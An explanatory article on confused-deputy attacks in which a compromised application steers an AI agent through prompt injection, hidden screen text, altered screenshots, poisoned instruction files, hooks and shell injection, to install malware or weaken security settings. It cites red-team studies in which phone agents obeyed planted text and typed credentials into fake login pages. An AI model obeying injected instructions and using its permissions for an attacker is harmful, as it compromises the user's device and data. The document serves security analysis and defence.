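# How a compromised application could use an AI agent to install malware or weaken security controls

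## How can a compromised application act through an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, for instance by running commands or tapping buttons. Some agents work on people's own computers and phones, where they can open files, change settings and install programs. The operating system limits what each program can do, but an agent may have much broader permissions than other apps on the device. A compromised application, meaning one that acts on an attacker's behalf, may not have permission to install anything or switch off a malware scanner. This restriction matters much less if the application can get the agent to do these things.

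A compromised application that tricks an AI agent into misusing its permissions is carrying out a confused deputy attack, a term computer security has used since 1988. Language models add a new problem because they take instructions as plain text and cannot reliably identify who wrote them.

### How an agent observes, decides and acts

An agent works in a loop. At each step, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe it, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do next, and makes a tool call, which is a request to some piece of software to do a definite thing such as search a database or run a command. The result comes back as a new observation and the loop starts again. They write the choice of action at step t as

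a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

where f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and observations, and M_t is whatever the agent keeps in memory from one session to the next. The ~ sign means that the model samples its action from a range of likely ones, so the same situation need not produce the same action twice.

The model behind an AI agent receives the user's request together with any web pages the agent opened earlier and the contents of any app it has looked at. Some agents use an app much as a person would. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agents that use vision to click, type and scroll, and warns that hostile content could lead an agent to install malware. Other agents use a connector, a program that offers an agent tools or data from an application, often through a shared standard called the Model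 Context Protocol (MCP).

This mixing of sources makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in what a model reads so that the model treats them as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV to tell the model to approve it, and the model does. SQL injection is a similar, older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by writing database queries in a way that keeps commands and data apart whatever anyone types. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can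 train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data off for it. Both methods make an attack less likely, but the model's underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish instructions from data.

An agent sometimes should follow instructions in outside text. A user who asks it to follow a recipe, for example, wants it to use the recipe's oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction that arrives through content, rather than from the user, as indirect prompt injection only if it comes from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A compromised application may not meet the first condition. In their running example, a cooking assistant, the pantry database is an authenticated source and recipe blogs are not. An app that the user installed and deliberately connected to the agent would presumably also count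 as authenticated. If an attacker took over that app, its instructions would still pass a check on the source, so the defence would depend on judging whether the action serves the user's task. Siu and colleagues treat that judgement as an ideal test that real systems can only approximate, for example by using another model as a judge.

### How operating systems guard installation and settings

The main barrier to untrustworthy programs on Windows, which predates AI agents, is administrator approval. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* (UAC stands for User Account Control) explains that most installers write to system folders and protected parts of the registry, Windows' settings database, where usually only an administrator can write. When Windows recognises an installer, it requests an administrator's password or consent before the program runs with the extra rights. The owner can choose how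 often these prompts appear. At the two middle settings, Windows gives notice when a program tries to change the computer, but not when the user changes Windows settings. That distinction becomes unclear when an agent, itself a program, clicks through the settings menu as a user would. At the lowest setting, Windows approves administrators' requests without showing a prompt.

Android runs each app in a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and functions the app can reach. Google's *App security* explains that different apps run under different user IDs, so one app can reach another only through channels the system defines. An app that needs more than its sandbox allows must have a permission. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, Android grants low-risk permissions at installation, shows the user a dialog for "dangerous" ones (such as location and contacts),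 and reserves special permissions for particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps.

Operating systems also check code signatures, which are cryptographic marks that tie a program to whoever signed it. When someone opens a program downloaded from outside the App Store on a Mac, Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that nobody has altered it, and that Apple has scanned it for known malicious content (notarization). According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, Gatekeeper also asks for the user's approval the first time the program is opened, and users can override Gatekeeper or turn it off. Apple says the signature itself proves that nobody has tampered with the software since the developer built and signed it. A signature has proved even less on Android, where developers may sign with certificates they issue to themselves. Google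 is tightening this by requiring developers in participating app stores to verify their identities. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* gives a start date of 30 September 2026 for users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and 2027 for the rest of the world. Even with a verified identity, the owner learns only who made a program and has no evidence of what it will do.

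Desktop systems have restricted apps less tightly than phones have. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026), Microsoft acknowledged that users increasingly saw apps override their settings and install additional software without their consent. It announced that Windows would move towards running only properly signed apps by default, and would show phone-style prompts when an app tries to install other software that the user did not intend.

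All these guards depend on which program or account makes a request. They don't take into account what prompted the request, which for an agent may be anything it has just read.

### How an application comes to serve an attacker

Some apps are malicious from the day of release. Cybernews' *Hundreds of PCs infected with malware downloaded directly from Microsoft Store* reports that researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found four that attackers had published in the official Microsoft Store between September and November 2026. Three generated login codes and one enlarged images. All of them worked as advertised and had valid signatures, but each could also download further malware. The malicious code went ahead only on machines that relied on Windows Defender, Microsoft's own scanner, and it added exclusions, which make the scanner skip certain items. Unit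 42 counted 220 active victims, who had followed common advice in assuming that a signed, working app from the official store was safe.

Other apps start out legitimate and are compromised later, often through their updates. AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, regularly fetches instructions from its maker's servers. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered the files there for five to ten minutes at a time and then restored the originals, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). Any copy of the program that checked in during one of those periods could download a malicious package. The program compared the package with a checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, but the checksum came from the same altered file as the download address, so the attackers supplied one that matched.

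The text editor Notepad++ was compromised in a similar way. The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) quotes its developer, Don Ho, as saying that the break-in occurred at the company hosting the editor's website, not in the editor itself. Some users who requested an update received malware instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Notepad++ Update Hijacking Linked to Hosting Provider Compromise* adds that the attackers exploited weak update checks in older versions, and that analysts found no flaw in the editor's own code. Even a line-by-line expert review of that code would have found nothing malicious.

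Attackers tampered with both the official downloads and the automatic updates of two small Windows utilities, Q-Dir and DesktopOK. IntelFusions' *Hackers poisoned Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads with a RAT* (2026) reports that the malicious installer ran a genuine, signed copy of the program, so everything looked normal on screen, while it fetched a remote access trojan in the background. An attacker can also compromise an app through a dependency, a library of other people's code that the app includes and that runs as part of it.

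None of these attackers needed an AI agent, but their cases show how an attacker can gain control of a program that its user has good reason to trust.

An app that only displays an attacker's content, such as a mail program showing a hostile email, is working as intended and is not compromised. But an agent that reads the email takes in the attacker's words by the same mechanism as it would from a compromised app, so experiments with hostile emails and web pages are also relevant to compromised apps. These experiments may somewhat understate the problem, because the sender of an email can write only what the mail program will carry, whereas someone who controls the app can decide what the agent reads and when, and can show the user something else.

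### The confused deputy

The classic account of the trick is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) was stored in a directory named SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so they gave it the right to write to files in that directory.

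The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy spends most of the text on what was to blame, and shows that the obvious fixes work poorly. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, since people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra right. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify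 which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", but some programs needed more than two hats, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its requester that is tricked into using that authority for the requester. This can happen when a program has ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone authorised to enter. The compiler only had to name the billing file to open it, because access depended on the compiler's authority and not on whose request it was carrying out. Hardy and Miller and colleagues favour capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference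 that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the billing file, which the user did not have.

An agent that runs commands with the full rights of its account is using ambient authority. Text on a screen, like the file name in Hardy's story, can refer to any program or setting without carrying the right to use or change it. Hardy's remark about code that becomes wrong also applies to agents. Hostile text can make a model that only summarises documents produce a bad summary. If the same model is given a tool for installing software, this weakness becomes dangerous, even though nobody has changed the model. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, makes the same distinction. It classes indirect prompt injection with the threats to an agent's reasoning, and confused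 deputy attacks with those that appear once the agent can use tools.

Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what an attacker gains by confusing it, since they cannot count on preventing the confusion.

Siu and colleagues give the condition in formal terms. Let R be the set of permissions in a system, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent's action accesses a target and

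(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

An agent can access a resource for a requester who isn't allowed to access it. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary, and the agent answers. This is a form of privilege escalation, which means gaining the ability to do something that the system's rules deny to a program or user.

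In that definition the requester is an authenticated user. When the requester is a compromised app instead, the first half of the condition becomes (app, target) ∉ R. Siu and colleagues say that the agent should act with the user's permissions and not its own, which is enough in the salary case. But a laptop's owner is usually allowed to install software on it, so if the agent checks the app's request against the owner's rights, the request passes. To stop it, the system would have to establish that the instruction came from the app. Siu and colleagues point out that this information is not explicitly available in today's agents. It has to come from inference about what happened inside a neural network.

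### From foothold to weakened device

The attack has four stages: the app gains a foothold, it reaches the agent, the agent acts, and the device ends up with malware or weaker protection. Suppose someone has used the same notes app for years. The operating system lets the app read and write its own notes, use the network and show its windows, but not install software or interfere with the malware scanner. The same person runs an agent that can read what is in other apps, run commands and change settings.

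An attacker breaks into the company that hosts the app's downloads, much as happened to Notepad++, and the app's next update contains the attacker's code. This breaks the assumption that the vendor wrote whatever arrives through its update channel. At this point the attacker has only the app's own access, which on this device is limited to the notes and a network connection.

Next, the compromised app has to get text to the agent. One way is to wait until the agent requests data from it. For example, a user asks the agent to make a task list from last week's meeting notes, and the agent opens the app to fetch them. The app returns the real notes with an added passage that presents installing an extra component as part of the task. Whoever set up this arrangement assumed that an app the user chose would return only the user's data. The agent's next action now depends on both the user's request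 and the attacker's passage.

The attack may fail at this point, because the model may ignore the passage or stop to ask the user about it. If the model mistakes the passage for a step in its task, it downloads the component and starts the installer. This meets the formal condition, because the app had no right to install software and the agent used its own right to do so for the app. The assumption that an agent's actions express its user's wishes fails here, since the user wanted only a task list.

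The operating system then receives a request from a program that has the right to make it. If the installer needs an administrator's consent, the user may well approve the prompt, because they asked the agent for something and are waiting for the result. A signature check might not help either. In the AOMEI attack, Help Net Security reported, the software the attackers installed included Radmin, a genuine commercial tool for controlling computers remotely. A genuine product can have a genuine signature, so it could pass the check and still let the attacker operate the laptop from elsewhere.

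The added passage could instead have contained an instruction to change a setting, such as adding a scanner exclusion or giving the notes app a wider permission. The agent would then install nothing, so a malware scanner would have no new file to examine. But the change would give the app authority it lacked before, which it could use later without going through the agent again.

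## What does the attacker gain that the application did not already have?

The notes app in that example could reach only its own files and the network, so the attacker gained a lot from an agent that could run commands and change settings. Many desktop programs are much less restricted. The strongest objection to worrying about this attack is that someone who already runs code through such a program can usually do the damage directly, without tricking a language model into doing it.

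Browser makers have long taken this position on their own products. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, explains why the project does not treat attacks by local software as security flaws. Anyone who can run software with the user's privileges can alter programs, change configuration files, and read any data the account owns and send it elsewhere. Chromium concludes that neither Chrome nor any other application can defend against this. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, from Microsoft's Edge browser team, adds that a program started by a Windows user can normally load its own code into another program running at the same or a lower level of privilege. Such a program may not need to persuade an agent to act, because it can run code inside the agent's process and use that process's rights.

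Both arguments assume that the compromised app can do whatever the user's account can do. Whether that is true depends on the device and on how the user has set up the agent.

### Subtracting the app's authority from the agent's

Authority is the set of actions that the operating system will let a program perform. If A_agent is the agent's authority and A_app is the app's, the attacker's gain is

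G = A_agent \ A_app

where the backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". A_app has to include whatever the app can achieve by taking over other programs, or the gain will look larger than it is.

| Situation | App's authority | Agent's authority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app without permissions, agent that controls the screen | Its own files and windows, usually the network | Most of what the user can do by touch | Large |
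| Desktop program and agent under the same user account, neither sandboxed | Whatever the account can do | Whatever the account can do | Little or none |
| Desktop program under the user's account, agent under a restricted account | Whatever the account can do | A few folders and the apps open to it | None, unless the app is sandboxed |

The objection mostly fails on phones, because Android's sandbox prevents an app from acting with the user's full authority. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous and tested it against six open-source Android agents. The app used the agents to send text messages, delete files and uninstall other apps, which it had no permission to do itself. Android had confused deputies before it had AI agents. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent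 Systems* (2026), an app without location permission obtains the phone's location by exploiting the system settings app. That attack gives access only to location data, whereas an agent that operates the screen can use nearly every app on the phone.

An agent can also use the permissions of the apps it opens. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a hostile calendar invitation led Google's Gemini assistant to open Zoom and a web browser on an Android phone. The researchers could then stream video of the user and collect details of the user's meetings. Gemini's built-in tools did not have all the permissions needed, but the apps it opened did. The attack began with an invitation rather than a compromised app, so it is better evidence about the size of A_agent than about how an app would exploit it.

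On a desktop, by contrast, an agent gives a compromised application running under the user's account almost no authority it did not already have. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, says that in manual mode the agent's file tools ask before reading or writing outside the folder where the agent started. A shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has turned on sandboxing. But an ordinary program under the same account can already write to all of those places.

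An attacker can gain the use of administrator rights through the agent if someone starts the agent with those rights and the app has none. Apple prevents one version of this in Xcode, its programming environment. According to Apple's *Agentic Coding and Privacy*, Xcode will not launch a coding agent while Xcode is running in a highly elevated state.

Microsoft has been testing agents with less authority than their users, so an ordinary desktop program would already have more access than the agent. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview in which the agent has its own account, runs in a separate Windows session rather than on the user's desktop, and can reach only a few of the user's folders, such as Documents and Downloads. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025) counts six such folders, and adds that access control lists, which record who may open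 what, keep the agent's account from exceeding the permissions of the user who enabled it. Microsoft later clarified that the agent cannot open even those folders by default, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*.

A sandboxed app could still benefit. The access control lists limit the agent to what the user can do, but a sandboxed app may be able to do far less. If the user gives the agent access to the Documents folder, a notes app that can open only its own files could use the agent to reach the other files there.

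Limiting what the agent can do, as well as restricting the account, can reduce the attacker's gain. OpenAI's *Sandboxing* explains that Codex, its coding agent, runs local tasks in a sandbox by default, with limits on files, commands and internet access, though the Windows version is experimental. In June 2026 Microsoft released an early preview of a toolkit that lets developers set similar limits on agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says the toolkit is meant to let agents do useful work without the full authority of the user's session. The same compromised app could therefore pose quite different risks to two people using the same agent, depending on the limits in place.

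### Reach into other devices and accounts

Subtracting the application's operating system permissions from the agent's misses some of what an attacker could gain, because those permissions apply to only one device. The agent may also hold logins to online services and connections to the user's other machines.

An agent's connections can extend to other computers. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines, and its central program, the gateway, can run commands on other devices that the owner has paired with it. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, anyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the owner has given to those tools. By default, the gateway and the paired devices run commands without an approval prompt. A compromised app on one computer might therefore reach a second computer on which the attacker has no code. This follows from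 OpenClaw's documented design, not from a reported attack.

*ToolJack* (2026), by Jeremy McHugh of the AI security company Preamble, provides firmer evidence of a more limited kind of reach. It describes an attack on Claude Desktop and the browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read and operate web pages. The two communicate through a relay server. McHugh started, as the objection assumes, with a program already running under the victim's account. The program copied the login token for the victim's Claude account without needing administrator rights or the user's consent. The relay checked which user a token belonged to but not which device had sent it, so a token from one machine also worked for the browser extension on any other device signed in to the same account.

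McHugh then took the extension's place and answered Claude's requests with invented results. In one test, the victim had four browser tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both of which McHugh had made up. The design treated anything arriving through the authenticated channel as coming from the user's browser. The results weren't signed, so Claude couldn't tell false ones from real ones.

Some of the invented pages contained instructions to run commands. Claude rejected them in dozens of attempts, and McHugh never managed to run code through the agent. The attack did make Claude give the user false summaries. These could also lead to malware, because a user who trusts a summary may install whatever it recommends. The refusals are encouraging, but McHugh tested only one product with a limited set of hostile texts, so a better attempt might still succeed.

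ToolJack gave the attacker little new on the machine where it started. McHugh concedes that an attacker in that position can already record keystrokes, take screenshots, read files and inject code into other programs. The attacker gained more on the victim's other devices, where they needed no program of their own. Even there, control of the browser channel is much less than the ability to install software.

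The case that an agent gives the attacker something new is weaker for signed-in accounts on the same machine. *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026), by the Chinese security firm Antiy, warns that Claude Desktop's link to the browser can reuse the user's logged-in sessions with banks, employers and other sites. The report is strongly worded, and it relies on an attack chain that researchers deduced from the design, without evidence that anyone had used it. It also says that Anthropic later added a switch for authorising the link. ToolJack's first step was to copy a session token without the agent's help. Malware running under the user's account could often do the same with tokens for other sites, so the agent would mostly save it work.

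### Actions that look like the user's own

Security software often considers which program performed an action. A notes app that starts an installer looks suspicious, but an agent that starts one may be doing what its user asked. An attacker could benefit from that ambiguity even without gaining new authority.

The evidence for this is partly indirect. Microsoft says it runs its agents under a separate account partly to distinguish their work from the user's. For agents that run in the user's own session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tags that mark which processes an agent started. Microsoft would have less reason to build these features if an agent's actions were already easy to tell apart from the user's. A tag also identifies only the agent, so an investigator would still have to work out which app's text had led it to act.

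None of the commercial malware scanners that Qian and colleagues tried flagged their Android app. The app contained no code for sending messages or deleting files, because the agent did both. These scanners examine an app's code, but software that monitors activity on the device might still have detected the deletions, whichever program was responsible.

Malware can already hide behind trusted programs in other ways, including the code injection that the Edge team describes. It is unclear how much better an agent would hide it. Neither Microsoft nor Qian and colleagues compare how often security software catches the same harmful action when malware performs it and when an agent does.

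### Adapting to an unfamiliar machine

Ordinary malware follows steps its author wrote in advance, and it may fail if a folder has a different name or an update has moved a setting. An agent can notice the difference and try something else. So an attacker could ask for a result, such as disabling a scanner, without knowing which scanner the victim uses.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites laboratory work on a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm spread across computers of different kinds, using a language model to plan how to break into each one. The experiment shows that models can do this sort of planning, but not that an agent working for its owner would do it on an app's behalf. Qian and colleagues come closer to showing this. The agents they tested would return to the attacker's app to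 retry a task that seemed to have gone wrong, which let the app chain several harmful steps together. Real attackers have also seen some value in borrowed agents. In August 2025, malicious versions of the Nx programming tools, already running on victims' computers, used AI agents installed there to search for valuable files.

However, an attacker whose app has internet access doesn't need the victim's agent for its intelligence. The app could send a description of the machine to a model of the attacker's choice and follow the instructions it returns. That model might also be less likely to refuse than Claude was in the ToolJack tests. The victim's agent costs the attacker nothing and may have stored useful information from earlier sessions, but these seem more like conveniences than new powers. An agent that has both adaptability and extra authority is more worrying, because it could carry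 out actions that an outside model could plan but the app has no right to perform.

### Should agent vendors defend against local malware?

Anthropic's security team decided that ToolJack fell outside its threat model, which sets out the attackers a product is supposed to withstand. According to McHugh, the team classed it as "Informative" because the attack began with a program running as the same user, and Claude Desktop does not try to defend the boundary between such programs. The team also raised much the same objection as the browser makers. McHugh calls this position reasonable and in line with industry norms.

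Anthropic's published rules are less explicit. Its May 2026 bug bounty policy, which governs rewards for reporting flaws, excludes physical compromise and dependency hijacking but doesn't mention malware running under the user's account. For a Claude Code mode that accepts file edits automatically, the policy holds the user responsible if other software then runs an edited file.

OpenClaw goes further than Anthropic's published rules. It treats anyone who can modify the gateway's local files as a trusted operator, and it accepts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. Its developers assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and they tell owners to limit what the agent can reach. This position is consistent, but it leaves owners with much of the work of securing the agent.

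The argument for excluding local malware is that a vendor should not promise protection it can't provide. Even if Claude Desktop had blocked ToolJack, the same program could still have read the user's files. The Edge team presents its exclusion as less permanent than Chromium's wording suggests. It keeps attacks that steal stored passwords out of scope "until more defensible mitigations are put in place", and says Microsoft is investing in such protections. Stronger separation between desktop programs would therefore weaken the case for the exclusion.

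AHA!, a group that publishes security flaws, took the opposite view of a different problem in Claude Desktop. The app's Cowork feature runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) reports that Claude Desktop checked that the disk file was present and had the expected version label, but did not check its contents before starting the virtual machine. A program running as the user could alter the disk, and Claude Desktop would still start the altered version. The design wrongly relied on the file staying the same after it passed a check at download.

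This attacker, too, already runs code as the user. AHA! argues that the flaw is still valuable because it turns a single foothold into lasting, hidden access inside an environment that developers trust. AHA! itself issued the flaw's CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws, and estimated its severity score at 8.7 out of 10, so neither settles the argument. AHA! says it told the vendor on 3 May 2026 and received no response. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* lists upgrading beyond version 1.2278.0 as the solution.

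The attacker's gain is less disputed when the application and the agent run under separate accounts, because the attacker crosses a boundary that the operating system already enforces. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-46406* describes a flaw in Claude Code that could let one user of a computer read a more privileged user's output, or cause that user's process to overwrite a file. Version 2.1.128 fixed the flaw.

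Excluding local malware seems reasonable when the agent and the malicious program have the same powers on the same machine, but it is harder to justify when the agent can do more. Even Chromium says it may treat a flaw as a valid vulnerability if it lets someone use part of Chrome to gain higher privileges on the device. By the same reasoning, an agent vendor should care if an ordinary program can use an agent's administrator rights or its control over another computer. The exclusion makes little sense on phones, where the operating system isolates apps from each other.

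McHugh also expects attackers to need local access less often as more agents work remotely, so a stolen cloud login might be enough for a similar attack. With OpenClaw's paired devices, an agent can already spread a security problem from one machine to another.

### When the agent adds nothing

If the app can already do what the attacker wants, the attacker doesn't need the agent. For example, the malicious Microsoft Store apps that Unit 42 found could download more malware and add scanner exclusions without an agent. An agent gives the attacker no extra access if the app is unsandboxed and runs under the same account, the agent has no administrator rights, and the app can reach every login and device that the agent can. The attacker may still want the agent for its ability to plan or the cover it provides.

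A tightly confined agent may be equally useless to the attacker. Matsuoka points out that an agent without write access cannot delete protected data, whatever instructions it receives. The agent has to be able to do something that the attacker wants and the app can't do. The app also needs some way to influence the agent. If the agent never reads anything from the app and the app cannot interfere with the agent's tools, files or screen, the attacker cannot use the agent's extra authority.

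## Through which channels can an application influence an agent?

An app can influence an agent only through something the agent reads, runs or listens to. The five channels are the screen, files that several programs share, messages between the agent's own parts, the links and commands that start an agent, and the connectors and skills that extend it. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a kind of task. Each channel depends on an assumption that a compromised app may be able to make false.

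| Channel | What the agent's design assumes | What the app needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The agent sees what the user sees | Nothing special for its own window; on Android, a special permission to draw over other apps |
| Shared files | A file still holds what the agent or its owner put there | Write access to the folder |
| Messages between the agent's parts | Only the agent's own parts are sending and listening | Often nothing beyond the ordinary means of reaching other programs on the device |
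| Direct launch | The user wrote the opening prompt | The ability to open a link or start a program |
| Connectors and skills | Descriptions, results and instructions are honest | The user's decision to connect or install it |

### The screen

Phone agents read the screen from screenshots, Android's accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured description of the text and buttons on display, and screen readers also use it. Both sources can include text that the phone's owner cannot see.

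*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports seven attacks on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each agent runs on a PC and controls an Android phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that the phone's owner has to enable. The researchers built the attacks into one Android app and ran each attack 20 times on each agent. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all seven.

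| Attack | Permission the app needs | Agents that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing very faint text over the screen | Draw over other apps | None |
| Drawing text under the rounded corners or camera cutout | Draw over other apps | None |
| Covering an app with a fake login page | Accessibility service | None |
| Altering the saved screenshot | Shared storage | MobA |
| Intercepting text on its way to the phone's keyboard | None | AppAgent, AppAgentX |
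| Reading text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | None |
| Turning typed text into a command on the PC | Depends on how the app gets the text to the agent | Open-AutoGLM |

The researchers tested six vision models on the faint text at opacities from 2% to 20%. Each model read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level, and four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, never missed it. People generally can't see text below about 5% opacity, according to earlier vision research cited in the paper. The corner attack works because a phone's display has rounded corners but its screenshots are rectangular, so they include a few pixels that nobody looking at the phone can see.

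These tests show that hidden text reaches the model, but they don't establish whether the model follows instructions hidden this way. The faint text was a neutral phrase, and a trial counted as a success if the model could read it. The corner test used an instruction, but the agent still only had to recognise the words.

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obeyed planted text. It reports 420 trials on two other open-source phone agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open-weight models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. In most trials, the text told the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the build number. One version put this text only in the accessibility tree of a test app, whose visible window looked harmless. With MobileRun, this version succeeded in 95% of trials using Gemma and 65% using Qwen. An overlay from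 an app other than the one in use succeeded in only 50% and 5%, respectively.

Across all the attacks, success ranged from 82% for MobileRun with Gemma to 15% for Mobile-Use with Qwen, so both the model and the software around it matter. Each combination had only five trials, and a model might be warier of a request to delete files than of one involving a harmless build number. Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the accessibility tree lowered the attacks' success rate in three comparisons but raised it slightly in the fourth, so it didn't reliably help.

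An app needs no special permission to put hidden text in its own window, but the agent has to open that window. The fake login page requires the app to run as an accessibility service, a powerful role that the user has to switch on. When WeChat opened, the researchers' app covered it with a copy of the login page, and all five agents entered the user's credentials in every trial. But an accessibility service can already read what people type in other apps, so the agent adds less to the attacker's powers than the 100% success rate suggests.

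No design change fully closes this channel, because an agent that operates apps has to read them. Increasing the contrast of screenshots can expose some faint text, and checking which app is in front before and after each action can reveal a fake page. Zhang and colleagues know of no straightforward software fix for the corner attack, although an agent can mask the corners. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend labelling each piece of text with the app it came from and whether the user can see it, so that the agent can treat it as data. They have not tested this, and it would need support from Android, which currently gives agents like these no trustworthy way to tell a genuine system dialog from an overlay.

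### Shared files

Four of the five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage before copying it to the PC. An app with access to that storage can alter the screenshot between these two steps. The interval lasted from 50 to 500 milliseconds, and the attack succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials against each of the four agents. The false text never appears on the phone's screen, so a user watching it would not notice the attack. The text can also be hard to find in the saved screenshot, because the models could read text hidden in slight changes of colour.

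MobA resisted the attack because it sends screenshots straight to the PC without saving them on the phone. The other agents could adopt the same design without changing their models.

Agents also take instructions and settings from files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which someone takes files the agent can open, writes in them an instruction to run a command, and then asks the agent to read them. The agent runs the command without explicit consent. If an agent looks for instruction files by itself, for instance in the Downloads folder, an app may not need to wait for such a request.

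A file that the agent reads while planning may influence it especially strongly. MobileRun stores written guides to individual apps, which its planning model reads before choosing what to do. Deivasigamani and colleagues added an unauthorised task to one of these guides, and the attack succeeded in all 20 trials, with both models. They edited the guide themselves, so the result shows how strongly the guide influences MobileRun, but not whether another app could edit it.

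Some files can cause harm without influencing the model. Many coding agents support hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. The security company Tenable describes malware that looks for installed coding agents by name and adds a hook to each one it finds, so that the malware runs every time the developer starts a session. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls a plugin's update can also change its hooks. Hook commands run with the user's privileges, sometimes without the model observing them, so even a model that always refused harmful requests would not stop them. In the paper's tests, Microsoft Defender detected none of the malicious plugins, and three static scanners together missed 47.5% of them.

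On a desktop, an unsandboxed program running under the same user account as an agent can usually edit the agent's settings without extra permission. To prevent this, the agent's developers would have to store its instructions and hooks where other programs cannot write, which generally requires a separate account or a sandbox. Asking the user to approve every changed hook would help against a hijacked plugin update, but less against local malware that could also edit the record of approvals.

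### Messages between the agent's own parts

Many agents consist of several programs that send each other messages. The phone agents have a controller on the PC that needs a way to type on the phone. Android has no dedicated channel for this, so some use a keyboard app made for software testing. Open-AutoGLM sends the keyboard all its text by broadcast, a kind of message that any app on the phone can sign up to receive. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use broadcasts only for less common characters, such as accented letters or Chinese.

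The researchers' app intercepted private details in all 20 trials against each of these three agents, without any permission. The attack failed against AppAgent and AppAgentX because they type through ADB directly. It lets an app read the agent's messages but not control the agent. Developers can prevent it by sending each message to one specific receiver, or by accepting only receivers signed by the developer.

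An accessibility service can capture text that an agent types through ADB, and did so for all five agents in every trial. Android itself passes the text to the service, so restricting access to shared memory and temporary files, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would not stop this attack.

The most serious of the seven attacks crosses from the phone to the PC. When the model outputs text to type, the controller inserts it into an ADB command. Four of the agents passed the whole command to the PC's shell, the program that interprets commands, without neutralising characters that have a special meaning there. Text that the model had read on the phone could therefore run as a command on the PC. In the test, the attack opened the Windows calculator in all 20 trials against each of the four agents. It failed against Open-AutoGLM because that agent encodes the text first.

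This flaw resembles SQL injection and, unlike prompt injection, has a complete fix. The controller can pass the text as a separate argument, so the shell never interprets it.

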